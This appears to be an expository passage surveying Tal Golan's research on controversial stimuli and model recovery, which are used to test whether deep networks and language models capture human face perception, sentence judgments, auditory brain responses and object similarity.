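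With randomly chosen frontal faces, no two of the six networks differed significantly. With controversial turned faces, inverse rendering and a network trained to reproduce photographs of faces performed best. On photorealistic faces, the best network overall was one trained to identify people in photographs. When Guo and colleagues pooled all the conditions, inverse rendering tied for best with the face-identification network and one trained to categorize objects. Two of these three networks are discriminative, and all six remained well below the noise ceiling. Guo and colleagues suggest that human face perception may serve both generative and discriminative goals. The data are compatible with that, but they do not single out the generative account the way the 2022 result seemed to.

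### Sentences that divide language models

In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022; published version 2023), Golan, Siegelman and colleagues applied the method to text. They compared nine language models, each of which gives any sentence a probability. Two counted sequences of two or three words, two were recurrent networks, and five were transformers, the architecture behind today's chatbots. A hundred native English speakers read pairs of eight-word sentences and chose the one they would be more likely to encounter.

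The models did not differ significantly on random pairs of sentences from Reddit comments, and even the two-word counts did quite well. So the team searched the same source for pairs on which two models disagreed. One pair was "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand" and "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him". A model called ELECTRA gave the sentence about rust the higher probability, while GPT-2 gave it the lower one. All ten people who saw the pair chose the one about rust.

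The team also synthesized sentences by replacing words one at a time to lower a sentence's probability under one model without lowering it under another. "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" became "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys", which was improbable under GPT-2 but at least as probable as the original under ELECTRA. On synthetic pairs, the three weakest models scored far below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

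GPT-2 predicted people's choices best across the whole experiment but was still significantly below the noise ceiling. Its weakness was clearest when people chose between a natural sentence and an altered version that GPT-2 rated at least as probable. People tended to prefer the natural sentence, so GPT-2 scored below chance, as did every other model in the same test. Because these pairs deliberately target a model's likely mistakes, the scores are evidence that blind spots exist but don't measure how often they matter in ordinary text.

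All nine models in the ranking date from 2020 or earlier, and far stronger ones have since replaced them. The team thought that better next-word prediction might close the gap between models and people, but an experiment on GPT-2 cannot show whether it has. The models differed in both training text and design, so the study does not explain why GPT-2 ranked first.

### Sounds and brain responses

Another group had reported that GPT-2 explained nearly all the explainable variation in brain responses to natural sentences. Golan, Siegelman and their co-authors expected such matches to weaken when researchers chose stimuli to challenge the models.

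Later work on hearing found just that. In *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy*, Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2025) compared a standard network for recognizing spoken words with an adversarially trained version of it. They used each network to predict fMRI responses in the auditory cortex, modeling every voxel (a small block of brain tissue) as a weighted sum of the network's units. In data from 30 people listening to natural sounds, the two networks did about equally well because their predictions were almost the same.

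Skrill and colleagues synthesized one set of sounds for the whole auditory cortex, because designing a separate sound for each of thousands of voxels would be impractical. Their program pushed the covariance between the two networks' predictions toward zero in every voxel, so that one network's predictions would be as little help as possible in guessing the other's. It also kept the predicted responses varied, because small differences in the brain's response would be lost in the scanner's noise.

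They then scanned six new people. On natural sounds, the networks were again almost indistinguishable. On the controversial sounds, the adversarially trained network predicted brain responses slightly better than it had for natural sounds, while the standard network's accuracy fell to nearly zero. The sample was small, but the effect appeared in virtually every voxel. It also fits the 2020 results on photographs, where adversarial training brought discriminative networks closer to people.

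### Unnatural stimuli and the choice of candidates

People's answers to optimized noise might reflect guessing more than vision, since nobody needs to recognize such images. The second 2020 experiment is open to this objection. In pilot runs, some participants gave zeros to every synthetic image, so the team told later participants that each image contained hints of at least one category and offered a bonus for detecting difficult ones. People's answers still matched one another more closely than any model's answers matched them, so they were not random. But the instructions encouraged people to report faint resemblances that they might otherwise have ignored.

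The method does not depend on strange images, since natural sentence pairs taken from real comments also separated the language models. In the 2026 face study, controversial faces mostly widened the differences between networks without changing their order within each kind of face. For example, the advantage of inverse rendering over one other network on turned faces grew from 0.07 to 0.31 on the study's transformed correlation scale. In the digit experiment, however, the order did change. An accurate model of human vision should do well on both ordinary and controversial images, and none of the models tested in 2020 was best on both.

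A second worry is that both models in a pair may be wrong. This happened often in 2020, when people saw nothing in images that two models had confidently labeled. A controversial stimulus guarantees evidence against at least one model, but not necessarily in favor of the other. The noise ceiling shows how far even the better model is from predicting people's responses, but not what a more accurate model would look like.

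A harder objection to answer is that the ranking also depends on which models the researchers include. The program creates images for particular pairs of models, so adding a model changes the stimuli as well as the list of competitors. A new model could beat the current winner, and it could also lead to images that expose weaknesses nobody had looked for. Testing every combination becomes impractical as the number of categories grows. Ten categories give 90 ordered category pairs for each pair of models, but a thousand give 999,000, so Golan and colleagues proposed testing only a sample. They also noted that they had used a single trained network for each model, although training the same design again can produce somewhat different answers. The 2026 face study trained three copies of each network for this reason, but all of them shared one architecture, so its ranking may not apply to other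 architectures.

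## Research at Ben-Gurion: when does a good fit identify the right model?

In 2023, the year Golan joined Ben-Gurion University, he took part in a published dispute over what deep networks can tell us about human vision. Researchers often call these networks the best models of human vision because they label photographs more accurately than other models, make errors more like people's and predict brain activity better. *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) started the dispute by arguing that good predictions don't imply a shared mechanism. A digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock but works in an entirely different way. Similarly, objects with similar shapes often have similar textures in photographs, so a network that relies on texture could predict the responses of a brain that relies on shape.

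Bowers and colleagues wanted controlled experiments, which change one property of an image and leave the rest alone, for instance by replacing photographs with line drawings. Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how well they predict brain and behavioral data, includes data from such an experiment. But it averages over the conditions, so the score doesn't show the effect of each change. Bowers and colleagues concluded that current networks explain almost none of the findings from psychologists' experiments.

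In *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) accepted that current networks leave many findings unexplained, but said that every other kind of model does too. They argued that no list of failures can refute all networks, because networks can in principle implement any mechanism the brain might use, and that the failure of one network often suggests a better one. For example, after researchers found that networks relied too much on texture, others developed training methods that made them rely more on larger-scale structure.

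Golan and colleagues also defended the phrase "current best". A network gives a definite prediction for any image, so researchers can test it on images that nobody had in mind when building it. A purely verbal theory does not allow this. They argued that a good model should account for results from both controlled experiments and large sets of natural images. Controlled experiments can test precise questions but may miss what makes natural scenes hard to see, while the natural images cover more but may fail to separate one mechanism from another.

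Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues replied in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (2023) that they had never proposed abandoning networks, and that improving standard networks was the first of four approaches they had recommended. They objected to exaggerated claims. They also denied that a useful model must be able to process photographs. JIM, a network from 1992, recognizes only simple line drawings, but it captures people's sensitivity to how an object's parts fit together, which they say current networks do not. They added that controlled experiments had revealed the networks' reliance on texture, while Golan's group had named no insight from uncontrolled experiments. They described the group's case for calling networks the "current best" models as "more marketing than a scientific statement".

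The two sides hardly disagree about whether to keep using networks. Golan's logical point is sound, but it doesn't answer the objection that nearly all the networks tested so far fail on the same psychological findings. Wichmann and colleagues (2023) took a middle position in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*. They listed many such failures but noted that some newer networks already favor shape much as people do, and that "today's limitations are often tomorrow's success stories". The remaining dispute is over how much a good prediction reveals about mechanism, which Golan's laboratory has since tried to measure.

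### Why networks treat mirror images alike

Researchers can also run controlled experiments on a network itself by changing its training and observing the effect. Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024) did this in *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* to explain a finding from the monkey brain. Golan is the last author, and the work probably dates from his years at Columbia, since the paper does not list Ben-Gurion as an affiliation.

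Macaques have a series of small cortical areas that respond to faces. Neurons in the middle of the series respond to particular views of a head, and those at the end respond to a person's identity from any view. An area called AL lies between these stages. Its neurons distinguish a profile from a frontal view but respond similarly to left and right profiles.

Farzmahdi and colleagues found the same pattern in AlexNet, a well-known network for recognizing objects, at the layer that first combines signals from the whole image. They trace it to the many objects that have matching left and right halves, so that their mirror images belong to the same category. Learning to recognize such objects gives the network features whose map of responses flips when the picture flips. The next layer adds up the responses across the map, so their order doesn't matter. If one row of the map is 0, 3, 1, the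 mirrored picture gives 1, 3, 0, and both add up to 4.

To find out what in the training produces the mirror pattern, the team trained four networks of the same design. One learned ten categories of animals and vehicles and developed the pattern even for faces, which were not among its categories. Another learned the digits on house numbers, most of which are not symmetric, and hardly showed the pattern. The last two saw identical images, in which the team had mirrored half of the digits. The network that learned to give a 7 and a mirrored 7 the same label developed the pattern for faces, but the one that learned the mirrored digits as ten extra categories did not. Since the images were the same, the difference must have come from the task.

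This is strong evidence about the networks but weaker evidence about monkeys, because it shows one way the pattern can arise without showing that the brain uses it. A vision transformer, which has a different architecture, did not show the pattern. However, the explanation can be tested. It predicts that areas at the same stage as AL that respond to other things should also respond similarly to mirror images of symmetric objects, possibly including objects the animal has never seen.

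### Predicting the odd one out

Avitan and Golan asked how well good predictions identify the right model. They studied representational alignment, the degree to which a network and people treat the same items as similar. Their human data came from THINGS, a public collection with 4.7 million human judgments. For each judgment, a participant saw photographs of three objects, drawn from a set of 1,854, and picked the odd one out.

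A network's response to a photograph is a list of numbers, one per unit. To measure how similar two photographs are for the network, the team multiplied the two lists entry by entry and added up the products. The network's choice of odd one out is then the photograph that is not in the most similar pair. People are less consistent than that, so the team turned the similarities *S* into probabilities with a rule called softmax:

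*p*(*a* is the odd one) = exp(*S*bc/*T*) / [exp(*S*ab/*T*) + exp(*S*ac/*T*) + exp(*S*bc/*T*)]

Suppose the similarity is 2 between a cat and a dog, 1 between the dog and a car, and 0 between the cat and the car. The temperature *T* controls how random the choices are. When *T* is 1, the exponentials of the three similarities are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the car is the odd one out with probability 7.39/11.11, or 0.665. The probability is 0.245 for the cat and 0.090 for the dog. Raising *T* to 2 lowers the car's probability to 0.51.

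Researchers can use a network's responses unchanged or first adjust them to fit human choices. If people judge by shape and a network has units for both shape and color, the adjustment can reduce the influence of the color units. The most flexible adjustment, called a full linear transformation, makes each new response a weighted sum of all the original ones. This adds many adjustable weights, as the table shows for a network with 1,024 units. The accuracies are for predicting human choices about photographs not used in the fitting, where guessing would give 33.3 percent.

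| Adjustment | Weights to fit | Average of 20 networks | OpenAI CLIP ResNet-50 | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 43.2% | 47.8% | 36.9% |
| One weight per unit | 1,024 | 49.4% | 55.8% | 39.9% |
| Mixing into 30 new features | 30,720 | 55.7% | 59.4% | 51.2% |
| Full mixing | 1,048,576 | 55.5% | 59.6% | 50.7% |

The noise ceiling is 67.8 percent because people often disagree about the same three photographs. With full mixing, several networks came fairly close to it, and none was significantly better than all the others. A researcher who cared only about accuracy would therefore choose one of the flexible methods, but couldn't then tell which of several quite different networks was best.

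### A test with a known answer

Nobody knows the true model behind human judgments, so human data can't show whether this kind of comparison finds it. Avitan and Golan therefore ran a model recovery test, in which they generated the data from a known model. Earlier tests of this kind on neural networks had mostly used noiseless network activity as the data, which makes the true model easier to identify than it would be with data from real people.

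The team first fitted each of the 20 networks to 4.5 million human judgments, using full mixing, and set its temperature so that its simulated choices would vary as much as people's do. One of the fitted networks, the source, then generated choices for new sets of three photographs in place of the participants. The team refitted all 20 networks, including the source, to these choices from scratch and tested them on photographs not used in the fitting. Recovery succeeded if the source made the best predictions. Each network was the source in 30 simulations for each amount of data, for a total of 600 per amount.

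The source often lost the comparison, even though some setting of its weights gives exactly the probabilities from which the team drew the simulated choices. With a few thousand choices, the comparison identified the source less than 20 percent of the time. With 100,000, a typical size for a smaller experiment, it succeeded less than half of the time, and even with 4.2 million, less than 80 percent. Guessing would succeed 5 percent of the time, so the comparison does provide some information about which network is the source.

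In these errors, CLIP ResNet-50, which OpenAI trained to match images with text, repeatedly came first on data that other networks had generated. It also has the highest accuracy on the real human data, but because it often comes first on other networks' data too, this is weak evidence that it represents objects as people do.

Networks with more units have more weights to fit, which could have given them an unfair advantage. The team therefore reduced every network to 500 features, giving each the same number of weights, but recovery did not improve. They also added ten networks and tested whether the winner was at least of the same type as the source, which is easier than identifying the source itself. With 4.2 million choices, the winner had the same kind of training objective as the source 73.7 percent of the time and the same kind of architecture 70.3 percent of the time, although there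 were only two kinds of architecture, convolutional networks and vision transformers.

### Why the wrong network wins

Avitan and Golan looked for the causes by predicting the source's lead over a given rival in each simulation. One cause was how much fitting to human data had changed a network's pattern of similarities. On a scale where 0 means no change, the change was only 0.17 for CLIP ResNet-50 but 0.54 for DINOv2. The source's lead was smaller when fitting had changed the source a lot, and larger when it had changed the rival a lot.

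This probably happens because the fitting method penalizes large departures from a network's original responses. If the source began far from human judgments, fitting has to recover a large change from noisy choices, while a rival that began close to those judgments needs a smaller change. Fitting also made the networks more alike because it pulled them all toward the same human judgments.

The other cause was the source's effective dimensionality after fitting, roughly the number of independent directions in which its responses vary:

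effective dimensionality = (Σ*λ*)² / Σ*λ*²

Each *λ* is the variance along one direction. Two directions with equal variance give 2, while variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.2. Sources with higher values were harder to identify. These are statistical associations across 20 networks, so they suggest where to look for the problem but don't prove how it arises.

When Avitan and Golan repeated the test at several levels of flexibility, they found that restricting the adjustment made the networks easier to tell apart but worse at predicting human choices. They recommend running a recovery test alongside a comparison, so that researchers know how far to trust the winner. They don't recommend just giving up flexibility, because even a network that works much as people do is unlikely to match them perfectly without adjustment.

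The study gives numerical support to the point Bowers and colleagues made with their clocks, at least for flexible fitting. But it covers only one behavioral task, and the problem could be milder or more severe in brain recordings, which contain many continuous measurements at once. The percentages also depend on which networks are in the set. More fundamentally, the model that generated the data was always among the candidates, whereas in a real experiment the true model, the human brain's own representation, never is. A method can therefore pass a recovery test and still mislead in a real experiment, though failing the test is a good reason to distrust it.

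Avitan and Golan propose three remedies. Researchers could change the stimuli, by testing networks on images unlike those used for fitting or on images chosen to make the networks' predictions differ. They could change the measure, for example by limiting the adjustment to what is biologically plausible or to the differences found between individual people. Or they could change the models, building in better assumptions so that the networks need less adjustment.

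### Robust networks against people

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, November 2026), a Ben-Gurion study with Golan as corresponding author, pursues the first remedy. It tested four leading image classifiers that adversarial training had made robust. Such networks had done comparatively well in Golan's 2020 experiments. But when the 2020 program set two robust networks against each other, people often saw nothing recognizable in the resulting images, so those images showed little about where people draw the line between one object and another.

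The new method searches for images that people can classify. It adjusts the input to BigGAN, a network that generates pictures resembling photographs, instead of adjusting pixels. In each round, the program tries 22 inputs, checks how confidently one classifier labels each resulting image as, say, a lion and the other labels it as a race car, and moves the search toward the inputs that worked best. The method needs only the classifiers' output probabilities, so it could also work on commercial systems whose internals are secret. The team made 1,008 images this way. Sixty people each judged 168 of them, choosing between the two categories.

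On images made so that two of the four classifiers gave opposite answers, the classifiers matched individual participants' choices between 48.6 and 51.3 percent of the time. The majority view of the other participants matched 85.0 to 86.8 percent. The classifiers' average had to be close to 50 percent, because every choice agreed with exactly one of the two classifiers used to make the image. One classifier could still have done clearly better than the rest, but none did.

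A more informative comparison used 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make the images. On average, they agreed with participants 67.3 percent of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3 percent of the time. The images were designed to make networks of this general type disagree, so the difference may well be smaller on ordinary photographs. But Reznik and colleagues took the predictions directly from the classifiers' outputs, without fitting them to human data, which could have hidden a mismatch.

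### The 2026 review

Golan, Heiko Schütt and Kriegeskorte describe the wider approach in "Making models disagree to learn how brains compute", a review published in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience* on August 28, 2026. According to Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026), the review begins with the difficulty that Avitan and Golan measured, then brings together recent methods for designing or selecting stimuli on which models disagree. It also connects these methods to Bayesian experimental design, which Golan had used in the 2022 face study.

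In the Zuckerman Institute interview about the review, Kriegeskorte says that the strategy could apply to any sense and to many other brain processes. He also says that he and his colleagues usually find that all their current models are wrong, although some are clearly less wrong than others. Better stimuli can't solve that problem alone, because they only help researchers choose among the models they already have. Avitan and Golan expect such stimuli to improve model recovery, but how much is unclear, because their simulations drew the photographs at random.
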